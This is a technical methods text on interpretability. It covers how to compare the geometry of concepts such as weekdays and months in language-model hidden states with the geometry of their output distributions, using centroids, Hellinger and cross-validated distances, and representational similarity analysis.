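Because readability depends on whitening, Rana also measures tightness in the original hidden states. It compares how far apart the centroids are with how widely the questions scatter around them:

$$T = \frac{G}{S}$$

$G$ is the squared distance of each centroid from the mean of all the centroids of that kind, averaged over the answers. $S$ is the squared distance of each test question's hidden state from the centroid of the answer the model gave, averaged over the questions. Hidden states grow longer with depth, which would make any distance increase from layer to layer. Dividing one by the other removes that effect.

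Tightness rises 16- to 25-fold from its lowest to its highest value in the four models. The steps into and out of the onset layer together account for 16% to 32% of this rise on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts equally. Two steps would account for only 5% to 13% if the rise were even across layers, so the onset is visible without whitening. Tightness then rises more slowly for about ten layers, so the groups continue to contract after the answer has become readable.

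Readability can be high even when tightness is low. For example, two answers might have centroids 4 units apart, with hidden states that scatter around them by a standard deviation of 1 in each of 128 directions. Then $G$ is 4 and $S$ is 128, so tightness is only 0.03. But only scatter along the line between the centroids can move a hidden state closer to the wrong one, so the nearest centroid is the right one about 98% of the time.

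Tightness also depends on group size. Even if the hidden states contained no information about the answer, the centroids of small groups would differ by chance. In that case, seven groups of seven independent questions would give a tightness of about 0.11 if the scatter were measured on separate questions. This makes it hard to compare tightness between sets with very different group sizes.

### Reading late in the network

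Wurgaft and colleagues take hidden states from the answer slot after layer 28 of 32 for all four of their concepts, because they want the concept geometry to be fully computed by then. Before averaging, they project the hidden states onto 64 principal components. Averaging first would give the same centroids. The projection removes nothing for weekdays (49 prompts) or letters (48 prompts), because the hidden states from n prompts vary in at most n − 1 directions, which is fewer than 64 in both cases. For months and ages, it can discard some of the variation.

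Layer 28 comes well after the model does the addition and after the circle of answers appears. It is also 13 layers after the onset in Rana's factual questions, and most of the tightening is over by then. Rana used an instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B and different questions, so the comparison is only a rough guide. Still, averaging at layer 28 is unlikely to include hidden states that do not yet contain the answer.

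A map made from a late layer may mostly describe the word the model is about to produce. With only four layers left, the hidden state affects the output probabilities fairly directly, so some similarity between activation centroids and behaviour centroids is expected whether or not the model organises the concept the same way in earlier layers. Gupta and colleagues raise this objection to the layer-28 results, and they find that moving around the ring changes the output smoothly at a late layer but in steps at an early one.

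When the model writes out its reasoning, the next word can differ from the final answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) found in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* that, in one such task, the hidden state just before a rejected option mostly identified that option. In another setting, however, the final answer was easier to decode.

Researchers had seen late hidden states group by answer before these papers. *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Doimo, Serra and colleagues, 2024) clustered the hidden states at the last token of multiple-choice questions without giving the algorithm the answers. It measured how well the clusters matched the answer letters with the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. After fine-tuning (further training on the task), the index reached about 0.25 in Llama-3-8B,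 0.45 in Llama-3-70B and 0.2 in Mistral 7B. With a few worked examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning, the index stayed below 0.05 for the two smaller models.

In early layers, the clusters matched the subject of the question, such as medicine or law. The index for subjects reached 0.82 in Llama-3-8B with five examples in the prompt. So the same position can reflect the topic in early layers and the answer in later ones, and how clearly it does so depends on the model's training and the prompt.

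### A procedure for choosing where to read

1. Decide which value the map should show. For a value named in the prompt, read at its name, or at the last token of the name if it has several. For a value the model has to compute or recall, read at the answer slot.

2. Save the hidden states after every layer, and record how the layers are counted. "Layer 15" can mean the vector that enters the fifteenth layer or the one that leaves it. Rana saves the vectors that leave each layer, while Doimo and colleagues read them just after the normalisation step at the start of each layer.

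3. Measure readability at each layer on training questions, for the answer and for anything else that varies, such as the starting day and the step. In the weekday set, one can hold out one starting day at a time, which removes one question from every answer group. If the hidden states contained only the step, this test would score 0% for the answer instead of 14%, because the held-out question's step would be missing from its own group and present in the other six. A dip below chance before layer 18 would therefore not be surprising.

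4. Find the onset layer and look at the size of the step there. If readability rises gradually, report the whole curve instead of a single onset layer. Leave out layers where the answer is hardly more readable than chance.

5. Compute the unwhitened distances between centroids at the onset, about ten layers later and at around 90% of depth. If the expected order appears only near the end, the map may reflect preparation for the output more than the way the model represents the concept earlier.

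6. Fix the position and layer before using the test questions, and report the results from the other layers as well.

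## Averaging the output distributions

Behaviour centroids come from the same runs and answer groups as activation centroids. The researcher doesn't have to choose a layer, because the model produces only one output distribution at the answer slot. But they still have to decide which tokens count as which answer and how to measure the distance between two distributions.

### From token scores to behaviour centroids

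The softmax function turns the model's score $z_t$ for each token $t$ into a probability:

$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

Wurgaft and colleagues apply the softmax to the whole vocabulary before they select the weekdays. If they applied it to the seven weekday scores alone, the seven probabilities would always add up to one. A prompt that the model was about to continue with "The" could then look the same as one it was about to continue with a weekday.

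They then add up the probabilities of each answer's different spellings. For example, "Monday" and "monday" are separate tokens, but both count towards Monday. The remaining probability goes into the "other" class. They average the resulting distributions within each answer group, then take the square root of every entry.

Without the adding up, different strings for the same answer would compete for probability, a problem that Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) described in *Surface Form Competition*. The more probability a model gives to "PC", the less is left for "computer". *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the loss as

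$$\sum_{\ell} \left( P(G_\ell) - P(\ell) \right)$$

where $\ell$ is the listed form of an answer and $G_\ell$ contains every string that expresses it. The same paper points out that competition can't change the model's top answer if the unlisted strings hold less probability than the gap between the two leading answers.

That condition is not enough for a map of distances. Suppose Wednesday has a probability of 0.70, Thursday has 0.03 and unlisted strings have 0.15. The unlisted probability is too small to overturn Wednesday's lead of 0.67. But if a third of it belongs to "Thu", Thursday's true share is 0.08 instead of 0.03. The order of the days in the map depends on small shares like this one.

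### Why take square roots

The Hellinger distance between two distributions $p$ and $q$ is

$$d_H(p,q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \sqrt{\sum_i \left(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\right)^2}$$

The Hellinger distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. Up to a constant factor, it is the ordinary straight-line distance between the square roots of the probabilities, so the usual tools for plotting points and fitting curves still work on those square roots.

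Ordinary distance is a valid metric on probabilities, although Wurgaft and colleagues justify the step by saying that the set of probability distributions is not a proper metric space. In practice, taking square roots gives more weight to changes in small probabilities. Raising a probability from 0.01 to 0.02 moves its square root by 0.041, while raising one from 0.90 to 0.91 moves it by 0.005, about an eighth as much.

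A worked example with three ordered values shows the effect. Suppose the model's outputs are

- A = (0.90, 0.08, 0.02)
- B = (0.05, 0.90, 0.05)
- C = (0.02, 0.08, 0.90)

We want A to be closer to B than to C. The table compares four distances, including two that *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) describes for comparing a model's outputs. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint, where the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $p$ from $q$ is $\sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$. The table gives the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence because the divergence behaves like a squared distance.

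| Distance | A to B | A to C | How much farther C is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.18 | 1.24 | 5% |
| Total variation | 0.85 | 0.88 | 4% |
| Jensen–Shannon (square root) | 0.79 | 0.88 | 11% |
| Hellinger | 0.70 | 0.81 | 16% |

All four give the right order, but in the first two rows the large probabilities dominate and the three points are almost equally far apart. The small probabilities determine the order, and Hellinger distance gives them the most weight.

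The drawback of this sensitivity is that a missing spelling can visibly shift a centroid, because a change in probability from 0.0001 to 0.0025 counts about as much as a change from 0.90 to 0.98. Recomputing the distances with total variation would show how much of the arrangement depends on tiny probabilities.

The Bhattacharyya distance uses the same square roots:

$$D_{BC}(p,q) = -\log \sum_i \sqrt{p_i q_i} = -\log\left(1-d_H^2\right)$$

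In the example, the Bhattacharyya distance is 0.67 from A to B and 1.05 from A to C. It ranks pairs in the same order as Hellinger distance but has no upper limit. Wurgaft and colleagues use it to measure how far a steered output is from the curve through the behaviour centroids. It is a poor choice for the map because a detour can be shorter than the direct route. For example, the distance from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) is 0.35, and from there to (0, 1) is another 0.35, but the direct distance from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is infinite.

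The "other" class also affects the distances. In the weekday prompts, Gupta and colleagues found 0.739 of the probability on the seven weekday tokens. They counted one token per day, so the remaining 0.261 may include other spellings and the start of longer replies such as "Two days after Monday is". If every centroid had the same 0.261 in "other", all Hellinger distances would shrink by the same factor, $\sqrt{0.739} = 0.86$, and the arrangement would stay the same. If the share differs between days, the distances partly measure how likely the model is to name a day at all. Reporting the "other" share for each answer would show whether it differs.

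### The ring in the outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues present the ring among the behaviour centroids as new, since the circle that Engels and colleagues found was in hidden states. The ring arises because the model assigns most of the remaining probability to the days next to the correct one, so the centroids of neighbouring days overlap more than those of distant days. For letters and ages, which do not wrap around, the behaviour centroids lie along an open curve.

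An invented example with seven centroids, one for each day of the week, shows how little probability this takes. Each centroid has a probability of 0.90 on its own day, 0.04 on each neighbouring day, 0.008 on each day two steps away and 0.002 on each day three steps away.

| Days apart | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellinger distance | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Ordinary distance | 1.22 | 1.26 | 1.27 |

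The seven points form a perfectly regular ring in calendar order when plotted along the two directions in which the square roots vary most. If the leftover tenth were spread evenly over the other six days, all pairs would be equally far apart and there would be no order to plot. The same would happen if the model were certain every time, since every pair would then be at distance 1. So the ring depends entirely on how the model divides probability among the wrong answers. Even in this tidy example, the two plotted directions account for only 53% of the variation among the centroids, which is easy to miss in a plot.

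The training text could supply this pattern. Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the text's next-word probabilities and the model's, and *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025) uses the inequality

$$d_H^2 \le \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}$$

to turn a small divergence into a small Hellinger distance. The distance between the model's outputs in two contexts can then differ from the corresponding distance in the text by at most the sum of the model's errors in the two contexts. A model that matched the text closely enough would therefore reproduce any ring that the text contained. The match has to be very close, however. With a divergence of 0.02 nats in each context (a nat is the unit of entropy and divergence when the logarithms are natural ones), the guarantee allows a discrepancy of 0.2. That is more than the whole difference between neighbouring and opposite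 days in the invented example.

### Confident errors that look like uncertainty

Averaging can produce the same pattern even when the model is never uncertain. Suppose that six of the seven prompts whose answer is Wednesday give Wednesday a probability of 1, and the seventh gives Thursday a probability of 1. The behaviour centroid has 0.86 on Wednesday and 0.14 on Thursday. Its entropy, the usual measure of how spread out a distribution is, is

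$$H(b) = -\sum_i b_i \log b_i = 0.41 \text{ nats}$$

although every single output has an entropy of zero. Seven prompts that each gave 0.86 to Wednesday and 0.14 to Thursday would have exactly the same centroid. The first model is sure of itself and sometimes wrong, while the second hesitates between two days on every question.

Confident errors can produce a ring even when no output has any leftover probability. If each of the seven groups contained one such error, always naming the following day, neighbouring centroids would be 0.81 apart and all other pairs 1.00 apart. A plot would then show the days in calendar order.

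The accuracy in *Arithmetic in the Wild* implies about four wrong replies in the weekday set. That is too few to link all seven days into a ring, so errors can't be the full explanation there. Errors are a more plausible explanation for the months. Calendar order among August to December, where wrong replies should be rare, would be better evidence than order among all twelve.

To check for confident errors, compare the entropy of the average with the average entropy:

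$$H(b_a) - \frac{1}{|Q_a|}\sum_{q \in Q_a} H(p_q)$$

Here $b_a$ is the behaviour centroid of answer $a$, $Q_a$ its answer group and $p_q$ the output distribution of question $q$. The difference is never negative. It equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the individual outputs from their centroid, so it measures how much the outputs vary across prompts. It is 0.41 for the confident model and 0 for the uncertain one. A large value doesn't always mean errors, since two correct outputs can differ in which neighbour gets the leftover probability.

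The researcher should therefore also recompute the centroids from correctly answered prompts only. If the ring remains, leftover probability within single outputs is enough to produce it. If it disappears, the result is harder to interpret, because the filter removes low-confidence errors along with high-confidence ones. An output with 0.45 on Wednesday and 0.50 on Thursday counts as wrong when the answer is Wednesday, but it is evidence that the model treats the two days as close. The entropy of each wrong output can be used to distinguish the two kinds of error.

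The order of the steps matters here too. The confident error in the Wednesday group would shrink from 0.14 to 0.03 if one took the square roots first, averaged them, rescaled the result to length one and squared it. Averaging the probabilities first keeps the numbers easy to interpret, since each is the chance of getting a particular answer when one picks a question from the group at random and samples the next token.

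The same ambiguity affects another result from Wurgaft and colleagues. In Llama 3.1 70B, they found separate weekday circles for different groups of steps and steered along them. The outputs had higher entropy for the groups with larger steps, and they suggest that the geometry could help calibrate the model's confidence. But the model may also give more wrong answers when the steps are larger. A group's activation centroid would then average the hidden states of right and wrong answers, and steering to it might produce a high-entropy output that none of the original questions produced. Comparing the two entropies on the unsteered outputs would show whether the model was less certain on each question or only less consistent across questions.

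### Answers of several tokens and concepts that are not answers

So far each answer has been a single token. For longer names, Rana ranks the candidate answers by the probability of their first token. When two names share that token, one also has to multiply by the probabilities of the tokens that follow. If "South" has a probability of 0.6 and "Africa" has a probability of 0.7 after it, "South Africa" has a probability of 0.42.

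Adding up the probabilities of an answer's written forms is feasible when the list of answers is fixed, even if each answer has many forms. To find out which hour a model would name, Gupta and colleagues added up the probabilities of 625 written forms of clock times, such as "7pm", "7 p.m." and "19:00". They used the continuations to distinguish forms that begin the same way.

Open-ended replies have no such list. *Sample What You Say*, a paper about training models to draw from a distribution stated in the prompt, defines the outcome distribution through a parser, a rule $\varphi$ that assigns each complete reply $y$ to an outcome $x$. *Sample What You Say* (2026) writes it as

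$$\pi(x) = \sum_{y:\,\varphi(y)=x} P(y)$$

and gives invalid replies an outcome of their own, which corresponds to "other". Hedged replies and replies with two answers could go there as well. Rana sets them aside, which is reasonable for labelling hidden states, but dropping them from a behaviour centroid would make the model look more decided than it is.

Nobody can list every possible reply, so in practice one samples replies and counts the outcomes. Small probabilities are the hardest to measure this way. An answer with a probability of 0.02 would be missing from 13% of samples of 100 replies, and in those samples the estimate of its square root would be 0 instead of 0.14. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* estimates this kind of error by bootstrap resampling, which means drawing new samples from the recorded replies to see how much the result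 changes.

A harder limit is that the concept has to appear in the output. In Gupta and colleagues' ordinary sentences, the weekday tokens hold only 0.021 of the probability. If each day's centroid had that share, no two centroids could be more than 0.14 apart, however clearly the hidden states separated the days. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that the answer in their tasks is the concept itself. They leave open whether the method extends to refusal, persuasion or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), where no single next token names the value.

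They did try one concept with no output word, the position of a car in a small video model that predicts the next frame. They calculated the probability of each position from how close the model's hidden state was to the average hidden state for that position. The behaviour centroids in this experiment therefore come from the same hidden states as the activation centroids, so some agreement between the two is guaranteed. An independent comparison would need probabilities that come from the predicted frames, for example from a separate program that locates the car in each one.

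## Comparing centroids by their distances

Seven weekdays give 21 distances between activation centroids and another 21 between behaviour centroids. Hellinger distance is a natural choice for the behaviour centroids. Several distance measures are available for the activation centroids, and the choice between them can change which of two answers is closer to a third. Without a correction, all of these measures overestimate the distance to answers with few questions.

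### Euclidean, cosine and whitened distance

Euclidean distance is ordinary straight-line distance. Adding the same vector to every centroid leaves it unchanged, but doubling the length of every centroid doubles it. Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two centroids as seen from the origin:

$$\cos(c_a, c_b) = \frac{c_a \cdot c_b}{\lVert c_a \rVert\, \lVert c_b \rVert}$$

Cosine distance does not depend on the centroids' lengths, but it changes when the same offset is added to all of them. Workshop slides by MRC CBU (2014), a brain research unit in Cambridge, similarly contrast Euclidean distance, which is unaffected by baseline shifts, with correlation distance, which is unaffected by scaling.

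Hidden states usually share a large offset that can hide the differences between answers. Suppose the offset has length 10 and the centroids for the seven days of the week form a ring of radius 1 at right angles to it. Neighbouring days then have a cosine of 0.996, and days three steps apart have a cosine of 0.981. After subtracting the average of the seven centroids, the cosines become 0.62 and −0.90.

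The offset doesn't change the order of the pairs in that example, but it can in others. Suppose three centroids are at (10, 0), (12, 0) and (10, 1). The first is twice as far from the second as from the third, yet its cosine is exactly 1 with the second and 0.995 with the third. Subtracting the mean changes these cosines to −0.76 and 0.32, so the third centroid is again closer to the first.

Centred cosines have three problems. Seven centroids that are all equally far apart have cosines of −1/6 with each other, so zero doesn't mean "unrelated". Dropping one answer from the set moves the mean and changes every remaining cosine. If an answer's centroid lies near the mean, its direction from the mean depends mostly on noise. Euclidean distance avoids all three problems, so it is the better default for a map of one layer. To compare layers, one can divide each layer's distances by their average,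 which removes the effect of hidden states growing larger with depth.

Whitened distance, which scales each direction by the variation along it, measures something else: how easily one can tell two answers apart. Neuroscientists usually scale by the variation within groups, which gives the Mahalanobis distance:

$$d^2 = (c_a - c_b)^{T}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (c_a - c_b)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the hidden states around their own group's average. Suppose the centroids for the days form a circle, but questions with the same answer scatter four times as widely from left to right as from top to bottom. Whitening turns the circle into an ellipse four times as tall as it is wide, which is misleading as a map of the centroids.

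The covariance is also hard to estimate. In the weekday set, 49 prompts in seven groups give only 42 independent deviations, while a hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries. When brain data are similarly scarce, Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Representational models*, shrink the estimate towards a matrix that treats the channels as uncorrelated. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, found that scaling each channel by its own noise always gave better distances than not scaling, and that using the full covariance sometimes improved the distances and never made them worse. But they judged distances by how well these distinguished competing models of brain activity, and 49 prompts are few for estimating a full covariance.

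### Why rare answers look far from everything

An estimated centroid $\hat{c}_1$ equals the true average $c_1$ of its answer plus an error $\varepsilon_1$ that comes from having only $n_1$ questions. Let $\sigma^2$ be the within-group variance, meaning the average squared distance of a single hidden state from its answer's true average. With independent questions, the error has an expected squared length of $\sigma^2/n_1$. The squared distance between two estimated centroids is

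$$\lVert \hat{c}_1 - \hat{c}_2 \rVert^2 = \lVert c_1 - c_2 \rVert^2 + 2\,(c_1 - c_2)\cdot(\varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2) + \lVert \varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2 \rVert^2$$

The middle term is as often positive as negative and averages to zero. The last term is a square, so it can only add to the distance:

$$E\,\lVert \hat{c}_1 - \hat{c}_2 \rVert^2 = \lVert c_1 - c_2 \rVert^2 + \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}\right)$$

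With a within-group variance of 1 and a true squared distance of 0.10, the expected results are as follows.

| Questions in the two groups | Expected squared distance |
|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 0.14 |
| 7 and 50 | 0.26 |
| 7 and 7 | 0.39 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.50 |

If a set has many common answers and a few rare ones, the rare answers will appear at the edges of the map, far from the common answers and from each other, even when all the true distances are equal. Adding reworded questions does little to reduce this effect. If the rewordings were near copies, two centroids at Rana's minimum of five questions about three subjects would behave like averages over three questions, and the expected squared distance between them would be 0.77.

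When all groups have the same size, every squared distance grows by the same amount. The pairs stay in the same order, but the differences between their distances shrink. On a perfect weekday ring, days three steps apart are 2.25 times as far from each other as neighbours. If neighbours have a true squared distance of 0.10 and each day has seven questions, the measured ratio is about 1.43.

The formula assumes that the errors of different centroids are independent, but whether they are depends on the design of the question set. In the balanced weekday set, the contributions of the starting days and steps cancel, so the bias is smaller than the formula predicts. In the 84-question month set, the contributions of the starting months cancel better for neighbouring answers than for distant ones. This uneven bias produces the false calendar ring worked out earlier. Schütt and colleagues warn of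 the same problem in brain recordings, where unequal noise or correlated measurements can give the distances a structure that comes from the experiment.

### Distances from two independent halves

Neuroscientists remove the bias by measuring each difference twice. They divide the data for each condition into two independent halves, A and B, and multiply the difference found in one half by the difference found in the other:

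$$\hat{d}^2 = (\hat{c}_1^{A} - \hat{c}_2^{A}) \cdot (\hat{c}_1^{B} - \hat{c}_2^{B})$$

This is the cross-validated distance. The difference estimated from each half is the true difference plus an error. Because the errors in the two halves are unrelated, their product averages to zero, and only the true squared distance remains. Schütt and colleagues extend this to more than two parts by averaging the product over all pairs of different parts, with the inverse noise covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$ between the two factors.

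*Reliability of dissimilarity measures for multi-voxel pattern analysis* (2016) compared several measures in simulations and four brain-imaging datasets and recommended the cross-validated Mahalanobis distance. One of its advantages is a meaningful zero. If two answers have the same true average, the ordinary distance between their centroids is still positive, while the cross-validated distance scatters around zero and is negative about half the time. A negative squared distance can't be drawn on a map, but one should keep it when averaging or correlating distances, because rounding it up to zero would bring back some of the upward bias.

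The same study found that continuous distances are much more reliable than the accuracy of a classifier trained to distinguish two conditions. Accuracy also stops being informative once it reaches 100%. *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation* used cross-validated distances because its classifier already distinguished the movements of different fingers almost perfectly. A classifier also distinguishes the weekdays perfectly at their own tokens, so its accuracy can't show whether Monday is closer to Tuesday than to Thursday.

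All the questions about a subject need to go in the same half, as in the split between training and test questions. Otherwise the halves are not independent and the bias returns. The choice of halves can also limit which differences the distance includes. The amputation study took its two halves from different recording sessions, so the distance captured only what stayed stable between sessions. For countries, half A could contain questions about people and half B questions about films. The distance between Argentina and Japan would then include only the difference common to both kinds of question.

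Splitting the 49 weekday questions into halves makes the cross-validated distance too small. The steps balance over the whole set, so if one half of an answer group has too many large steps, the other half has too few, and their errors point in opposite directions. It's better to ask all 49 questions again in a second wording and use each complete set as one half.

The unbiased estimate is still noisy. Suppose that two groups each contain seven independent questions with the values above, and that the scatter is spread evenly over ten directions. Splitting each group into three and four questions would give an estimate that is right on average but has a standard deviation of 0.21, about twice the true squared distance of 0.10. Averaging over all possible splits lowers the standard deviation only to about 0.17. With groups this small, one can't tell which of two neighbours is closer, whichever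 distance one uses.

If group sizes differ widely, one can also make them equal. *Neural representations of visual categories are dynamically tailored to the discrimination required* draws the same number of trials for every condition, computes cross-validated distances and averages them over 20 repetitions. Equal group sizes without cross-validation would make the bias uniform but not remove it.

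The same halves can also be used for behaviour centroids in square-root form. Taking the square roots after averaging leaves a small, separate bias, which matters most for answers with very low probabilities.

### Representational similarity analysis

Activation centroids have thousands of coordinates, while behaviour centroids for the weekdays have only eight, so one can't be subtracted from the other. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, faced the same difficulty when relating brain recordings to computer models, since nobody knew which unit of a model corresponded to which recorded channel. They compared distances instead of coordinates. Applying this method to centroids takes four steps.

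1. Put the distances between the activation centroids in a square table with one row and one column for each answer. The table is symmetric, so only the entries above the diagonal count. There are 21 of them for the seven weekdays and 276 for 24 countries.

2. Make a second table for the same answers in the same order. It can contain the distances between behaviour centroids, or the concept geometry itself, which for weekdays is one, two or three steps.

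3. Correlate the two lists of entries. Pearson correlation tests for a straight-line relationship between the distances, and Spearman correlation only compares their order.

4. Shuffle the answer labels of one table, moving each row together with its column, and compute the correlation again. Repeat this many times and count how often the shuffled correlation is at least as high as the real one.

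*Computational neural dynamics of goal-directed visual attention in macaques* gives an example of the fourth step. For pairs of places on a screen, it correlated the difference in neurons' responses with the physical distance between the places. The researchers shuffled the place labels 1,000 times and counted the correlation as significant if it exceeded 95% of the correlations from the shuffled labels.

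Shuffling the individual entries instead can make the p-value far too small, because the entries are not independent. Each weekday contributes to six of the 21 distances. Suppose that Sunday is far from every other day in both tables, perhaps because the model rarely gives that answer and its group is small, and that all other distances are equal. The correlation is then 1. Shuffling labels puts the outlier back on Sunday in one case out of seven, so the p-value is 0.14 and the match could easily be luck. Shuffling entries puts the six large values back in their original places only once in 54,264 tries. This would look like overwhelming evidence for a shared geometry, even though the tables agree only that Sunday is an outlier.

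Seven labels can be arranged in 5,040 ways, so a computer can try all of them. Rotating or reversing the week leaves the calendar distances unchanged, so 14 of these arrangements, including the real one, always tie. The lowest possible p-value for a calendar ring is therefore 14/5,040, or about 0.003.

Two shapes can differ even when their distances are highly correlated. On the perfect ring, days three steps apart are 2.25 times as far from each other as neighbours. For the invented output distributions used earlier, with 0.90 on the correct day, the same ratio between Hellinger distances is only 1.22. Yet the two tables of distances have a Pearson correlation of 0.998, because adding a constant to every distance in a table, or multiplying them all by a positive factor, doesn't change the correlation.

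A significant correlation is also not strong evidence for a particular theory. Schütt and colleagues consider the test against chance easy to pass, since very different representations tend to correlate when they all represent similar inputs similarly. They recommend comparing several candidate explanations with each other and with the noise ceiling, the highest score that the noise in the data allows. For the months, one rival table could contain the number of starting months that each pair of answers shares. If this table predicts the distances between activation centroids as well as the calendar does, the ring is poor evidence about the model. The correlation between two distance tables made from separate halves of the questions is a simple guide to the ceiling.

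There are only seven weekdays, so when all are included, the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of questions. Rana's 24 countries are a selection, so a claim about countries in general should also account for uncertainty from the choice of countries. Schütt and colleagues account for this kind of uncertainty by drawing conditions (here, countries) at random with replacement, leaving out distances between copies of the same condition, and repeating the comparison on each sample.

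Procrustes alignment compares the points themselves. It shifts, rotates, reflects and rescales one set of centroids until it lies as close as possible to the other:

$$\min_{s,\,R,\,t}\ \sum_a \lVert b_a - (s\,R\,c_a + t) \rVert^2$$

where $b_a$ is the behaviour centroid of answer $a$ in square-root form, $c_a$ its activation centroid, $R$ a rotation or reflection, $s$ a scale factor and $t$ a shift. Adding zeros to the shorter vectors gives both sets the same number of coordinates. The gap that remains at each answer reveals which answers fit badly, which a single correlation hides. A good fit still needs a label-shuffling test. If all seven days were equally far apart in both sets, some rotation would match them perfectly under any labelling.

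### Behaviour and hidden states for 5,000 nouns

The largest comparison of this kind uses words instead of answer groups. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a model's internal arrangement of 5,000 English nouns they could recover from its replies. They ran more than 17.5 million trials on eight instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

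In the forced-choice task, the model was given a noun and 16 candidates, and picked the two candidates most closely related to the noun. Each noun had 313 trials, which paired it once with each of the other nouns. In the free-association task, the model was given a noun and named five associated words, 126 times for each noun. Two nouns counted as similar in behaviour if the model gave similar responses to them, after reweighting to reduce the influence of responses it gave to many nouns.

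To measure similarity inside the models, Schiekiera and colleagues read the hidden state at the noun in four kinds of text. For the first kind, they averaged the hidden states over 50 web sentences. The other three were short prompts that focused on the word. They subtracted the mean over all nouns, took the cosine between nouns, and correlated these cosines with the behavioural similarities over 500,000 pairs. The table gives the correlation averaged over models, layers and kinds of text.

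| Compared with the model's hidden states | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Hidden states of the seven other models | 0.74 |
| Forced choice | 0.43 |
| FastText, a set of fixed word vectors | 0.20 |
| Free association | 0.18 |
| BERT, an older language model | 0.11 |

A correlation of 0.43 is well above what FastText or BERT achieves but leaves most of the variation unexplained. Agreement is weaker still among close neighbours. On average, only one of the five nouns nearest to a noun in the hidden states was also among its five nearest in forced choice. Other models' hidden states predicted the arrangement of a model's hidden states much better than its own behaviour did, so many models share much of this arrangement.

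To test whether behaviour adds any information specific to the model, they predicted the similarities among held-out nouns. FastText, BERT and the other models together explained 56.9% of the variation on average, and adding both kinds of behaviour raised this to 58.7%. Nearly all the gain came from forced choice. The average gain from forced choice was 0.022 with centred cosines but only 0.004 with uncentred ones, which would have been easy to miss.

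The low figure for free association is partly due to noise. Open replies vary so widely that two nouns rarely elicit the same words, which makes the estimated similarities unreliable. Forced choice agreed better with the hidden states for common nouns (0.47) than for rare ones (0.37), which the researchers also attribute to more reliable measurements.

Averaging over 50 web sentences lowered the forced-choice correlation to 0.35, compared with 0.43 to 0.46 for the three short prompts. The layer with the best agreement also moved from around 30% of the model's depth to around 72%. Schiekiera and colleagues suggest that natural sentences mix different senses and topics into the average. If so, more varied texts produce a better centroid only if the word keeps the same meaning across them.

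This agreement is weaker than the matching weekday rings of Wurgaft and colleagues might suggest, but the two results are hard to compare. Wurgaft and colleagues used a few values with a known order and read the answer slot four layers before the output. Schiekiera and colleagues used thousands of nouns that have no simple order, averaged over all layers, and measured behaviour in separate trials.

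### Near misses

Distances are also useful for a single question. Rana measured how far the hidden state of a wrongly answered question lay from the centroid of the right answer. He counts a wrong answer to an open question as a near miss if the model picks the right option in multiple choice in at least three of four orders of the options. He calls the other wrong answers gaps in knowledge.

At the onset layer, he ranks the centroids of the same kind by their whitened distance from the hidden state. If the right answer is Argentina and only Chile's centroid is nearer, the centroid rank is 2. The median rank of the right answer was 1 to 2 for near misses and 4 to 8 for gaps, depending on the model.

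Rana compares this score with output rank, which orders the candidate answers by the probability of their first token, and with confidence, which is the average log-probability per token of the model's own reply. He evaluates all three by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen near miss scores better than a randomly chosen gap, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.2-1B |
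|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses among wrong answers | 60% | 54% | 52% | 6% |
| AUC of centroid rank | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| AUC of output rank | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| AUC of confidence | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

The centroid rank is a slightly worse detector than the output rank in three of the four models, but it works early. In Llama-3.1-8B, the right answer is already a close competitor at layer 15 of 32. The kind of answer doesn't explain the result, because among countries alone the centroid rank scores 0.74 to 0.84, compared with 0.36 to 0.74 for confidence.

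The comparison with confidence is uneven, however, because both ranks require knowing the right answer and confidence doesn't. Nobody could use the centroid rank to flag doubtful replies when the right answer is unknown. There is also reason for caution about the figure for Llama-3.2-1B, because a model that guessed independently each time would pass the multiple-choice test on 5% of questions, close to the 6% observed, and the AUC there depends on at most a few dozen near misses.

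Group size could also affect the ranks. Estimating a centroid from $n$ independent questions adds $\sigma^2/n$ to the expected squared distance between a hidden state and that centroid, so an answer the model seldom gives ranks worse than it would with more questions. If gaps more often involve such answers, part of the separation is due to group size. Recomputing the ranks with the same number of training questions for every answer would show how large that part is.

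## Fitting a curve or surface through the centroids

A straight line between two weekday centroids leaves the ring. The line from Monday to Thursday, for example, crosses the middle, where no centroid lies. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore also measure distances along a smooth curve fitted through the centroids. The curve through the activation centroids is the activation manifold, and the one through the behaviour centroids is the behaviour manifold. The chord is the straight-line distance between two centroids, and the arc length is the distance along the curve.

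If arc lengths in the model's hidden-state space are proportional to those in its output space, the two spaces may share one geometry. Wurgaft and colleagues report correlations of up to 0.999. But a researcher has to choose an order for the centroids before drawing a curve, and using the same order in both spaces already makes the arc lengths largely agree.

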